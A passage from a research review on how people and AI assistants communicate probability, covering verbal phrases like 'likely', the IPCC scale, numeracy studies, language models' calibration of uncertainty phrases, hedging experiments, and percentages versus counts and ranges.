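van der Bles and colleagues note that reviews have found individuals fairly consistent in how they read a given word, although other studies dispute this because of context effects. If the reviews are right, an assistant could learn how a particular user reads "likely". It would probably have to learn this separately for rain and for disease.

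Verbal probabilities also have a direction. "A small chance" draws attention to the event happening, whereas "unlikely" draws attention to it not happening. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. A test that measured only the probability people inferred from each phrase would have found no difference between them.

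### The IPCC scale

Some organisations try to standardise these words by assigning each one a range of probabilities. The best-studied scale is that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. It has seven terms, including "very likely" for more than 90%, "likely" for more than 66%, "unlikely" for less than 33% and "very unlikely" for less than 10%. The ranges overlap, so something with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

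Other bodies define "likely" differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% at NATO, and the US intelligence standard that Wintle and colleagues tested sets it at 55–80%. A reader who learned one scale would misread the others. A language model trained on documents from all four would have no single official definition to learn from.

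*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a test of the IPCC scale on 25 samples of the public in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each conveyed. One group saw the words and could consult the translation table. The other saw the range printed beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table below shows how many estimates fell within the IPCC's range.

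| Term | IPCC range | Word with a separate table | Word with the range beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people read the sentences as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the extreme terms, but on average the share rose only from about 27% to 40%. Printing the range also made people's readings vary less and helped them tell the terms apart. Dhami and Mandel give a larger increase for the IPCC scale, from 28% to 54%, but even then almost half of the estimates fell outside the printed range.

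Some people may have understood the statement but disbelieved it. Earlier research by Budescu's group linked how people read such statements to their views on climate change. The unusual ranges may also confuse people. Wintle and colleagues got better results with the US intelligence standard, whose ranges do not overlap. They compared the word alone with three ways of adding the range: in brackets, in a table that opened with a click, and in a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word. They also asked each person for a lowest and highest value and measured how much that range overlapped the official one. The overlap averaged 32% for the word alone, 39% with the table, 40% with the pop-up box and 66% with brackets. Only about half of the people given a table or pop-up box ever used it. An assistant that explains its words on a help page will therefore reach few of its users.

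Budescu also suggests changing the definitions to fit the readers. His group used the American answers to work out the range of probabilities that people naturally give each word, then tested these ranges on British and Australian readers. About 40% of readings fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. An assistant could use such ranges to choose its words without teaching users anything, but most users would still take a word to mean a probability outside the range the assistant intended.

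Translation adds another source of error. The IPCC publishes its reports in six languages, and *Lost in Translation?* points out that each translated phrase must convey the same chance as the original. British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the official ranges, while Chinese readers' differed much more and varied more from person to person. Dhami and Mandel add that people reading in a non-native language find it harder to tell the terms apart. In Budescu's study, people reading in different languages interpreted the terms more similarly when the numerical range appeared beside the word, probably because numbers mean the same in every language.

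### Dhami and Mandel's case for numbers

Most speakers prefer to express uncertainty in words, but most listeners prefer to receive it in numbers. Dhami and Mandel call this the "preference paradox". The gap narrows when the stakes rise. Physicians prefer words less strongly when they describe a drug's more severe side effects, and policymakers have asked experts for single numbers instead of ranges. Dhami and Mandel conclude that both speakers and listeners want numbers when a decision is important.

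Vague words can help speakers soften bad news. In one study, participants had to tell a friend that the friend's stocks had a 50% chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to call this "a small probability", whereas those who only wanted to inform tended to say "evenly probable". Vague words can also reduce trust in the speaker. When an event happened after a forecaster had called it "unlikely", people lost more faith in the forecaster than if the forecast had been 20%.

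People also average and multiply chances less accurately when the chances are given in words. If two sources both describe a chance as fairly high, listeners tend to treat each forecast as separate evidence and conclude that the chance is higher than either source said. When the forecasts are given as numbers, listeners tend to average them. A farmer who hears "likely" from both the radio and an assistant may conclude that rain is very likely, even though both may be using the same forecast.

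Many speakers choose words because they think less numerate people will not understand numbers. Dhami and Mandel argue that this belief is mistaken. The better supported of their two main reasons is that less numerate people also do worse with words. They distinguish less clearly between the phrases, what a sentence is about influences their interpretations more, and those interpretations are further from official scales. Consistent with this, Wintle and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.25 between numeracy and agreement with the intelligence community's standard.

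The other reason is that numbers do not seem to put less numerate people at a special disadvantage. In one study, numeracy made no difference to how people used erroneous forecasts in their decisions, whether the forecasts came as words, numbers or both. In another, about a medicine's effectiveness, more numerate people remembered the figures better and gave estimates that varied less. But numeracy was unrelated to how understandable, useful or trustworthy people found the information, or to whether they intended to take the medicine. These self-reports are weak evidence of understanding, since people can find a message clear and still misread it.

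One problem in applying this to an assistant's users is that most of these studies test understanding of words by asking for a number. Someone who knows that "very likely" is stronger than "likely" may still struggle to express the difference in percentages, and researchers would record this as a failure to understand the words. They could check by having people answer with beans or put the phrases in order of likelihood.

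The other problem is that "less numerate" is relative to the sample. Dhami and Mandel acknowledge that one of the samples had fairly high numeracy overall. Few of these studies are likely to have included many people who cannot match 10% with 1 out of 10, a task that most adults in low-income countries failed. There is therefore good evidence that words do not solve the problem of low numeracy, but not that a bare percentage would work for someone who never learned percentages.

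### What words do well

Words have advantages over numbers. Children learn language before numbers, and most people find words easier and more natural to use. A word fits into a spoken sentence without interrupting it, and the listener has no figure to remember. Listeners also find the recommendation implied by a word such as "likely" clearer than the one implied by a number, which could help a farmer who only wants to know whether to move the maize. Dhami and Mandel accept that words may be ideal in most everyday situations.

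The strongest argument for using words instead of numbers is that they avoid false precision. An assistant that says "73%" implies a measurement, when the figure may be little more than a guess. Ulmer and colleagues warn that users may give such numbers more authority than they deserve, and suggest that a vague word can properly signal a vague estimate. This works only if the listener understands why the assistant is being vague. "Probably" could mean a well-founded 70% or a rough guess somewhere between 50% and 90%, and the listener can't tell which from the word alone.

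According to Wintle and colleagues, analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit tried a compromise between words and numbers from 2004 to 2011. They added a number out of ten to their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first because numbers, especially percentages, might look like scientific measurements. They later got used to the format, and the head of the trial reported that the numbers drew more attention to their judgements. This is one manager's account of professional readers, but the format may also suit people with limited numeracy because it is close to counting objects and short enough to say aloud.

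A word can still affect people's judgments when it comes with a number. Forecasters who said "unlikely, 20%" lost more credibility when they were wrong than those who put the number first. The European Medicines Agency recommends describing side effects with both a word such as "common" and a count. In a study of cancer treatments, this pairing led patients to expect more side effects than the precise number alone did.

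### How language models read and use the words

A language model has also learned its own associations between words and chances. Zhisheng Tang, Ke Shen and Mayank Kejriwal compared these with people's in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, published in *npj Complexity*. According to Ballon (2026), in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, ERNIE-4.0 and several LLaMA models to put numbers on 17 phrases in dozens of scenarios. The models' answers differed significantly from people's for 13 of the phrases.

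People and the models agreed closely on extremes such as "almost certain" and differed most in the middle of the scale. People took "likely" to mean about a two-thirds chance, while GPT-4 often put it near four-fifths. The models also tended to give "likely", "very likely" and "probably" overlapping values. GPT-3.5 was closer to people than the newer GPT-4 on several phrases. These models are now several generations old, so the exact gaps may have changed.

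The models' answers also depended on details that should not matter. Kejriwal (2026) writes in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that the estimates often shifted when the prompt changed from English to Chinese. This may reflect real differences between the languages, since Chinese readers of the IPCC scale also differed from British ones. The effect of gender is harder to justify. According to Ballon, when the researchers replaced neutral wording with "he" or "she", the models gave nearly identical values for some phrases across all scenarios. Kejriwal describes a change from "he" to "she", which suggests that the female pronoun caused the effect, but Ballon states that either pronoun did.

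The study measured how models interpret these words, which may differ from how they use them. If GPT-4 also used "likely" for answers to which it assigned an 80% probability, and people took it to mean 65%, the squared bias would be 0.15², or about 0.02, not counting disagreement among listeners. But a model could interpret "likely" as 80% and still use it for answers that are right half the time.

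AI assistants can misread these words when other people use them. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belém, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can judge how sure a speaker is without being influenced by their own beliefs about the statement. Duan and colleagues summarise the result as showing that those beliefs bias the models' judgement. An assistant that passes on a neighbour's "it will probably rain" could therefore make the forecast sound more or less certain than the neighbour meant.

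Models' use of these words also varies with the situation. Ulmer and colleagues gave commercial models different roles and asked them the same 250 trivia questions. When the model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. In a neutral setting, most models expressed it in only one of these ways or not at all. People also hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, but this kind of deference doesn't help a user who wants to know how reliable an answer is.

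### How VOCAL refits the words

Duan and colleagues measured how reliable a model's uncertainty phrases are by checking its answers. Their method, VOCAL, which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the table of 115 phrases. They built the table from three older studies and a meta-analysis, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. The studies used different questions, so the researchers converted the responses. For example, one study gave a range of 55% to 85% for "likely", which they entered as 70%, and they rescaled another study's seven-point confidence scale to run from 0 to 1. Combining the sources this way produces some odd results, such as a lower value for "absolutely certain" (92%) than for "certain" (96%).

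The researchers then told each model to answer questions using phrases from the list. They first scored the answers with the human values, averaging them when an answer contained several phrases. The usual measure of such scores is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 if the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The human values did better than 0.5 in seven of eight tests, but reached only 0.41 for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the answers that sounded more confident were more often wrong.

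VOCAL replaces the human values with ones fitted to the model's record. It takes 300 questions from each test set, marks each answer right or wrong, and adjusts the values until they predict the marks as well as possible. Suppose an answer contains a single phrase with value c. The penalty is −log c if the answer is right and −log(1 − c) if it is wrong. If the model uses the phrase n times and is right k times, the total penalty is

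−k log c − (n − k) log(1 − c),

which is smallest when c = k/n. If "likely" appears in 50 answers and 20 of them are right, its value becomes 0.4, whatever people think "likely" means. When an answer contains several phrases, the method fits their average, so they share the credit or blame.

Rare phrases cause trouble, because a phrase that appears twice could easily get a value of 0 or 1 by luck. VOCAL therefore adds a smoothing penalty, which for each pair of phrases is proportional to

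(similarity of the two phrases) × (difference between their values)².

This smoothing penalty pulls similar phrases towards each other, so evidence about common phrases can help with rare ones. The standard version measures similarity by the 3-grams that two phrases share. If these are sequences of three letters, as they probably are for such short phrases, "likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty would then pull opposites together but not synonyms. It is small, so it should do little harm to common phrases, but it could harm the rare ones it is meant to help.

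Refitting raised GPT-4o's score on the mathematics problems from 0.41 to about 0.6. VOCAL needs only one answer from the model, but it often did about as well as methods that have the model answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Values fitted to one model also worked reasonably well for others.

In the values refitted for GPT-4o on science questions, "almost certain" falls from 92% in the human table to 68%, "very likely" from 85% to 36%, and "likely" from 66% to exactly zero. All the values in the published comparison are multiples of 1/31, running from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they are ranks or rescaled scores and not the share of right answers. The zero therefore does not show that GPT-4o is never right when it says "likely". Three quite different phrases also have the same value of 36%. The comparison is better evidence that the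 model's order of phrases differs from the human one than of the probability each phrase stands for.

Even a perfect table of this kind would help only software. If it showed that a model's "very likely" answers are right 40% of the time, software could flag those answers or send the questions to a better model, but a farmer who reads "very likely" would still think of something like 85%. To help the farmer, the assistant would have to look up the 40% in the model's table, then use a table of how people read such phrases to choose one they take to mean about 40%. Duan and colleagues did not test this method on people. It could correct for the average reading of a phrase but not for differences between readers, and it would need a table of human readings for every language. Ulmer and colleagues found that such tables were scarce in English and practically non-existent in other languages.

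### "I'm not sure, but..."

Assistants often add a hedge without indicating how confident they are. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on how such hedges affect users. In September 2023, 404 people in the United States, split into four groups, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions online, using any sources they liked. Three of the groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", which the researchers adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The system was right on four questions and wrong on four.

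One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, the assistant hedged half of its answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The fourth group had no assistant, so its agreement figure is how often people reached the assistant's answer on their own.

| Group | Same answer as the system | Correct answers | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
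|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear" had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the experiment does not show that only the first-person kind works. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 70.9% of hedged answers and 84.7% of unhedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, which would also explain why people were less willing to use it.

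The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the system was as likely to be right when it hedged as when it did not. The hedges still helped because the system was wrong half the time, so any reason to check its answers was useful. On questions the system got wrong, a first-person hedge raised users' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. On questions it got right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, random hedges would stop helping once the system was right about three times in four, and would reduce users' overall accuracy by about 2 points if it was right 90% of the time.

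A good assistant has to hedge the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Ulmer and colleagues checked where commercial models placed their hedges and found that placement ranged from perfect to the reverse, depending on the model and the setting. In the worst cases, the models hedged mainly when they were right, so a user who checked only the hedged answers would have missed most of the mistakes.

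## Percentages, frequencies and ranges

When an assistant says "70%" instead of "likely", the user doesn't have to guess the probability. The user still has to understand the number, and how hard that is depends on the format. An assistant can give the same estimate as a percentage, a count such as "7 out of 10", a "1 in X" ratio or a range such as "60 to 80%".

### Percentages

To use "70%", a reader has to know that the scale ends at 100, see that 70 is most of it, and work out what it is a percentage of. Many people in low-income countries would probably struggle with the scale itself, since most adults there could not match 10% with 1 out of 10. Even educated people can misunderstand what a percentage refers to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013) gives the example of a doctor who warns that an antidepressant carries a "30–50% chance" of sexual problems.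 The doctor means 30–50% of the patients who take it, but a patient may expect trouble in 30% of his own sexual encounters. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues recommend naming the group and the period, as in "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes". Once a message does that, they consider percentages and counts equally suitable for a single chance.

Percentages are easy to compare because the total is always 100. Decimals make them somewhat less easy, and an assistant gains nothing by saying "71.4%" instead of "71%". A systematic review by Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, describes a large study in which people remembered a cancer risk best as a whole number and worse with each digit after the decimal point.

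Numeracy may also affect how large a percentage has to be before people act on it. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a survey that asked women with or at risk of osteoporosis how likely a fracture would have to be before they accepted medication. The median answer was 10% among the more numerate and 5% among the less numerate. The less numerate women may have thought of 5% as a larger risk, or they may have been more cautious, but the answers don't show which.

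### Counts out of a fixed total

To understand "7 out of 10", a reader has to keep two numbers in mind and see one as part of the other. The typical mistake is denominator neglect. *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* (Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2020) describes this as paying too much attention to how often something happened and too little to how often it could have happened.

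Garcia-Retamero and colleagues told participants that 5 of 100 patients who took a drug had died, compared with 80 of 800 who did not take it. The drug halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, but anyone who compares only the 5 deaths with the 80 will think it prevented nearly all of them. Among participants with low numeracy, 71% overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those with high numeracy. This is another reason for an assistant to use the same total when it compares rates. Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better with rates when the totals match.

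Larger totals can also make a risk feel larger, an error known as ratio bias. Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau note that people may prefer 9 chances in 100 to 1 in 10, although the first odds are worse. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people perceived the same risk as 11 percentage points higher when they read it as "x in 100" rather than as a percentage, and 13 points higher when they read it as "x in 1000". According to Trevena and colleagues, the gap between counts and percentages may be wider for people with low numeracy. But most of this research concerns small risks, and an assistant's confidence is usually well above 50%. If the bias also applies at those levels, "7 out of 10 were right" would sound more reassuring than "70%", and "3 out of 10 were wrong" more alarming than "30%".

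Researchers disagree about whether counts are easier to understand than percentages. Nguyen writes that counts such as "X out of 100 people like you" are consistently easier. Ancker and colleagues reviewed 99 articles on single probabilities and found the evidence conflicting. In the most credible relevant study, people were better at finding figures in a table of drug facts when it used percentages rather than rates per 1,000. One weaker study found that people remembered counts slightly better, and another found an advantage for percentages.

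Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the term "natural frequencies". Nguyen applies it to any count with a named group. Ancker and colleagues reserve it for a set of counts from one pool of people, used in problems that combine several probabilities. The strongest evidence for counts comes from such problems.

### "1 in X"

A "1 in X" ratio can be confusing because a larger X means a smaller chance, and comparing two such ratios means comparing fractions with different totals. The format is still common. *"1-in-X" bias* (Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon, 2018) cites a study in which about 80% of family physicians preferred it for telling patients about risks in pregnancy.

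In five experiments, 975 online participants read about the risk of catching a disease on a trip. For example, some read that the risk of malaria in Kenya was 1 in 13, and others read the equal risk of 7 in 91. The researchers asked for intuitive answers and chose ratios that are hard to calculate. In the four experiments with numerical scales, participants overestimated the risk by an average of 6.0 percentage points when it was written as "1 in X" and 3.5 points when it was written as another ratio.

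The answers also varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 and 14 points. Together with the averages, these imply a communication error of about 0.033 for "1 in X" and 0.022 for the other ratios. Both are larger than the 0.018 estimated earlier for the word "likely". The comparison shows that people can misjudge even exact numbers, but it is unfair to numbers in general because "7 in 91" is much harder to judge at a glance than "7 out of 10".

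People with lower numeracy overestimated more in both formats, but "1 in X" did not mislead them any more than it misled others. Participants who saw "1 in X" were also slightly more inclined to cancel the trip. Ancker, Benda and colleagues likewise conclude in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that the format changes how large a chance seems, although the evidence on what people then do is generally much weaker. Trevena and colleagues advise against ever using "1 in X".

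Another reason for an assistant to avoid the "1 in X" format is that X isn't a whole number for most chances above one half. To convey 70% confidence, the assistant would have to say "1 in 1.4", or give its chance of being wrong as "about 1 in 3", which rounds 30% up to 33%. A 40% chance has no whole-number version either, since it falls between 1 in 3 (33%) and 1 in 2 (50%).

### Ranges

Someone who reads that the chance of rain is "60 to 80%" has to understand that both numbers are probabilities, that the assistant is unsure which value between them is right, and that a decision still needs a single figure. Suppose rain would destroy a farmer's maize, worth 100, and moving it costs 65. A farmer who uses the bottom of the range will leave the maize outside, while one who uses the top will move it. If all the values in the range are equally plausible, only the midpoint, 70%, matters for this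 decision. The width matters if the farmer could wait for a better forecast, because that forecast could change the estimate more when the range is wide.

If every user took either 60% or 80% as the answer, the communication error would be 0.1², or 0.01, however they were split between the two. This is still less than the error for "likely", provided people stay within the range. Many readers of the IPCC's statements chose values outside the stated range, even though it was printed beside the word.

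There is little evidence on how often people take one end of a range as the answer. Trevena and colleagues describe a patient who turns 30–50% into 30%, but only as an illustration. Of the 218 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected for the first part of their review, only five compared ways of showing uncertainty. The closest evidence is a single study in which people identified information better from a plain rate than from a one-sided range such as "up to a 1 in 10 chance". An assistant that needs to give a range could reduce the risk of misreading by giving the best estimate first, as in "about 70%, but it could be anywhere from 60 to 80%". However, the range adds two numbers to the message, which may be too many for a listener on the phone.

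### A base-rate problem in percentages and in counts

Counts are most useful when people have to combine several probabilities. Trevena and colleagues give an example about a screening test for bowel cancer. In percentages, the problem is as follows. The probability of having the cancer is 0.3%. Of the people who have it, 50% test positive, and of those who don't, 3% test positive anyway. How likely is someone with a positive result to have cancer? (The published version has ".003%" for the first figure, a slip that shows how awkward small percentages are.)

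The answer requires multiplying each error rate or success rate by the share of people it applies to:

(0.003 × 0.5) / (0.003 × 0.5 + 0.997 × 0.03) = 0.0015 / 0.0314 ≈ 4.8%.

Expressed in counts, the problem starts with 10,000 people, 30 of whom have the cancer. Of those 30, 15 test positive, as do about 300 of the other 9,970. So about 315 people test positive, and 15 of them, or about 4.8%, have the cancer.

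The percentages refer to three different groups: everyone, people with cancer and people without it. The reader has to weight them by group size before comparing them. The counts all come from the same 10,000 people, so they are already weighted, and the reader only has to add 15 to 300 and work out what share of the total the 15 represent. Counts from separate groups don't have this advantage. A reader told that 50 of every 100 people with cancer test positive, and 3 of every 100 without it, may well conclude that the chance of cancer after a positive test is 50 out of 53, or 94%.

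People can solve many more Bayesian problems when the information is given as counts instead of probabilities. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved 7% of the problems with probabilities and 45% with counts. The largest gain among the four tasks was from 1% to 59%. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports a smaller rise, from 19.7% to 38.8%. Even with counts, more than half of the answers in both studies were wrong, and medical students and managers are not typical of people with limited numeracy. Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues (2016), in *Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results*, dispute that the benefit reaches the general public.

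This benefit may not extend to an assistant's confidence in one answer. An assistant that says "70%" has already done the calculation that counts would simplify. Rewording a percentage as a share of a group may not help much either. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes two experiments in which people did no better when percentages described a share of a group than when they described one person's chance. However, a later re-analysis found fewer correct answers to problems about individuals, so the question is not settled.

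A count can also be just a reworded percentage. Some researchers have tested problems in which a patient called Mary has a certain number of "chances" out of 10 of showing a symptom. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* objects to this wording, asking how many times Mary was tested. The same objection applies to an assistant that says "I have 7 chances out of 10 of being right", because there are no ten cases. A count could have an advantage over "70%" only if it referred to real cases that the user can imagine.

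### Building a count from past answers

Before an assistant can honestly say "of 10 answers like this one, about 7 were right", its developers need a record of past answers. They collect questions like those users ask, have the model answer them, and get someone who knows the subject to mark each answer right or wrong. They also record how confident the model was in each answer, for example by using the probability it assigned to that answer. They then group the answers by confidence and count the correct ones in each group. The table shows invented results for questions about farming.

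| Model's confidence | Answers checked | Right | What the assistant could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 400 | 324 (81%) | "About 8 out of 10 were right" |
| 70–89% | 300 | 207 (69%) | "About 7 out of 10 were right" |
| 50–69% | 200 | 104 (52%) | "About 5 out of 10 were right" |
| Below 50% | 12 | 5 (42%) | No count yet |

When the model is 95% confident, the assistant says "8 out of 10", because that is how often answers at that confidence level have been right. This corrects for the model's overconfidence without changing the model, although developers can also train a model to be better calibrated.

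The assistant then has to say which group the frequency refers to. "Answers like this one" could mean ten attempts at the same question, or answers to ten farmers with the same problem. It would be clearer to say, "We checked my answers to farming questions where I was about this sure. About 7 out of every 10 were right." The word "every" helps a little, because "7 out of 10 were right" could suggest that the developers checked only ten answers.

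A count from only ten checked answers would be a very imprecise estimate of the true success rate. With 7 right out of 10, the usual 95% interval runs from about 40% to 89%. With 70 out of 100 it runs from 60% to 78%, and with 207 out of 300 from 64% to 74%. The assistant should leave out the group with 12 answers or merge it with a neighbouring one. A range of "60 to 80%" is about as precise as an assistant can justify after checking a hundred similar answers.

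A large group can also mislead if it mixes subjects with very different success rates. Suppose that 200 of the 300 answers in the second row were about planting dates, of which 180 were right, and 100 were about pesticides, of which only 27 were right. "About 7 out of 10" is correct for the whole group, but a farmer who asks whether a spray is safe on beans should hear "about 3 out of 10". Splitting the group by subject fixes this but leaves fewer answers in each group. There may be a hundred checked answers about pesticides but only six about sprays for beans, which is too few to give a reliable success rate. Developers have to choose the narrowest group that still has enough cases, and check whether the success rate differs much between the subjects within it.

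If developers checked a model's answers only in English, they don't know how often it is right when someone asks in Chichewa, even when its confidence is the same. If the true rate in Chichewa were 50%, a farmer who believed "7 out of 10" would be off by 20 percentage points. Translating the sentence into Chichewa would make this error harder to notice, because the count would seem to come from Chichewa speakers' questions. The developers need a separate record of checked answers for each language, preferably based on questions its speakers ask. Until they have one, the assistant should say that the count comes from answers in English or leave it out.

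### Percentages against counts in AI advice

Cao and colleagues compared the formats in an experiment on skin-cancer screening. They recruited 50 people through local newsletters and student mailing lists. Participants were well educated and 26 years old on average, and none had training in diagnosing skin cancer. Each judged 15 photographs, three of which showed melanomas, then saw an AI's verdict and gave a final answer. The AI classified 12 of the 15 correctly. One group saw only the verdict. The other groups also saw the AI's confidence, either as a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or the calibrated figure expressed as counts out of 100 similar images.

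On their own, participants were right only 53% of the time, mostly because they suspected cancer too often. With the AI's help, they were right 67% of the time, still well below the AI's 80%. The table covers cases where participants initially disagreed with the AI.

| What participants saw | Switched more often when the AI was more confident | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | No | 8 of 18 |
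| Raw percentage | No | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated percentage | No | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated counts | Yes | 12 of 21 |

Only the people who saw counts adjusted their reliance to the AI's confidence, and they were also less likely to become overconfident. When a participant and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, the participant's own confidence rose by 13 points in the group that saw only the AI's verdict and fell by 2.5 points in the group that saw counts. Yet people followed wrong advice about equally often in every group, perhaps partly because the AI was sometimes wrong with high confidence. Before calibration, its confidence that one melanoma was harmless was 94%, although 86% of the participants had recognised it as cancer. A format that makes users respond to an AI's confidence does not help them when that confidence is misplaced.

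The result for counts rests on about a dozen people. A significant relationship in one group and none in the others does not show that the groups differ, which would need a direct test. The counts were also unusual. For an image with 72% confidence, participants read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The researchers had multiplied 100 by 72% twice. If the AI gave all 100 images the same verdict and confidence, it would call all of them benign, and about 72 would actually be benign. The double multiplication exaggerates differences in confidence, so the final count rises from 36 to 81 as confidence rises from 60% to 90%. Participants may have responded to this steeper change rather than to the use of counts.

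People who rated themselves as more familiar with probability and statistics were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with about 2.3 times the odds of switching. Cao and colleagues suggest that people who struggle with statistics may ignore the confidence figure or misuse it. But the analysis counted switches to right and wrong advice alike, so it shows that people more familiar with statistics relied on the AI more, but not that they judged its advice better. It also did not test whether counts were more helpful to people who knew less about statistics.

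*Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) tested a more natural count, the number of similar cases the AI had judged correctly. The 86 online participants imagined living in a retirement village where an AI predicted who was at risk of heart disease. One version gave the AI's confidence as "90%". The other added that the AI had been correct for 180 of 200 residents of the same age with similar test results. One group saw the percentage alone, another saw the version with counts, and a third saw both versions in turn.

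Adding the counts made little difference to how willing people were to accept a prediction, while the level of confidence mattered much more. On a seven-point scale, a stated confidence of 90% raised acceptance by about half a point compared with an explanation that gave no confidence, and 65% lowered it by a quarter to half a point. In the group that saw only the version with counts, a record of 200 cases raised acceptance and a record of 20 lowered it, so people may pay attention to how much evidence there is. However, the study used only four of the eight possible combinations of prediction, confidence and number of cases, so this effect could also come from people treating high confidence differently in good and bad news.

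Asked which version would help them make a better decision, the third group, which saw both, chose the counts in 90 of 116 cases and the percentage in 10. They always saw the counts second, and that version also contained the percentage, so they may simply have preferred more information. Numeracy had no detectable effect on acceptance, but participants rated their own numeracy at about 4.6 out of 6 on average. The researchers invented the confidence figures and measured only willingness to accept predictions, so the study cannot show whether counts lead to appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

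### Analogies for accuracy

Another way to explain a percentage is to compare it with something familiar. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reviews earlier experiments on medical risks, in which such comparisons had mixed results for people with low numeracy. In one study, familiar comparisons, such as with a car alarm's effect on theft, helped these people with easy problems. In another, analogies helped only highly numerate people distinguish larger risks from smaller ones.

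In one experiment, 281 people decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI. One group saw only the advice, and a second also read that the AI was 75% accurate. A third group read the accuracy figure and also read that this was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the percentage nor the analogies changed how much people relied on the system. Final decisions were right 54% of the time with the advice alone, 55% with the percentage and 48% with an analogy. People who always followed the advice would have been right 70% of the time. Numeracy was unrelated to reliance among people who saw an analogy. A follow-up in which 248 people each saw several analogies also found no improvement.

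The analogies failed partly because people knew different things about the comparison. Some had never taken a French train, and one participant distrusted the system because they distrusted weather forecasts. But even the analogies that people knew well and found useful did not improve their decisions. He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own skill at judging loans, in which case a clearer explanation of the AI's accuracy would not be enough. The 75% accuracy figure was also the same for every application, so even someone who understood it could not tell which advice to doubt. An assistant that gives the same accuracy figure with every answer would have this problem too.

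### Evidence from 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly replicated the comparison between percentages and counts. The closest recent experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), tested several kinds of support on abstract visual puzzles. Showing a predicted probability did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer alone. People who saw the probability overcame 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for those who read an explanation by a language model. The differences between the conditions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the probability may have helped, but this is unconfirmed.

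Even a figure that people understand and use may not lead to better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept the AI's confident recommendations than its doubtful ones. The participants' decisions did not improve, because the cases the AI was unsure about were also hard for them. A farmer who hears that only 5 out of 10 answers like the one they were given were right is in a similar position unless they can read a label or ask a neighbour.

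## Icon arrays, charts and highlighted text

An assistant with a screen can draw "7 out of 10" as well as say it. Seven filled circles followed by three empty ones make a small icon array. This is like bead counting, except that the assistant sets out the beads and the user reads them. Most tests of icon arrays come from medicine. Chatbots raise a further problem because one answer can contain several claims, some more likely to be right than others.

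### How an icon array works

A typical array is a grid of 100 figures, either circles or small human shapes, with the filled ones grouped at one end. For a 70% chance, seven rows of ten are filled and three are empty. A reader can count the filled figures or just see that they cover well over half the grid. Readers don't need to know that percentages end at 100, because they can see the whole grid.

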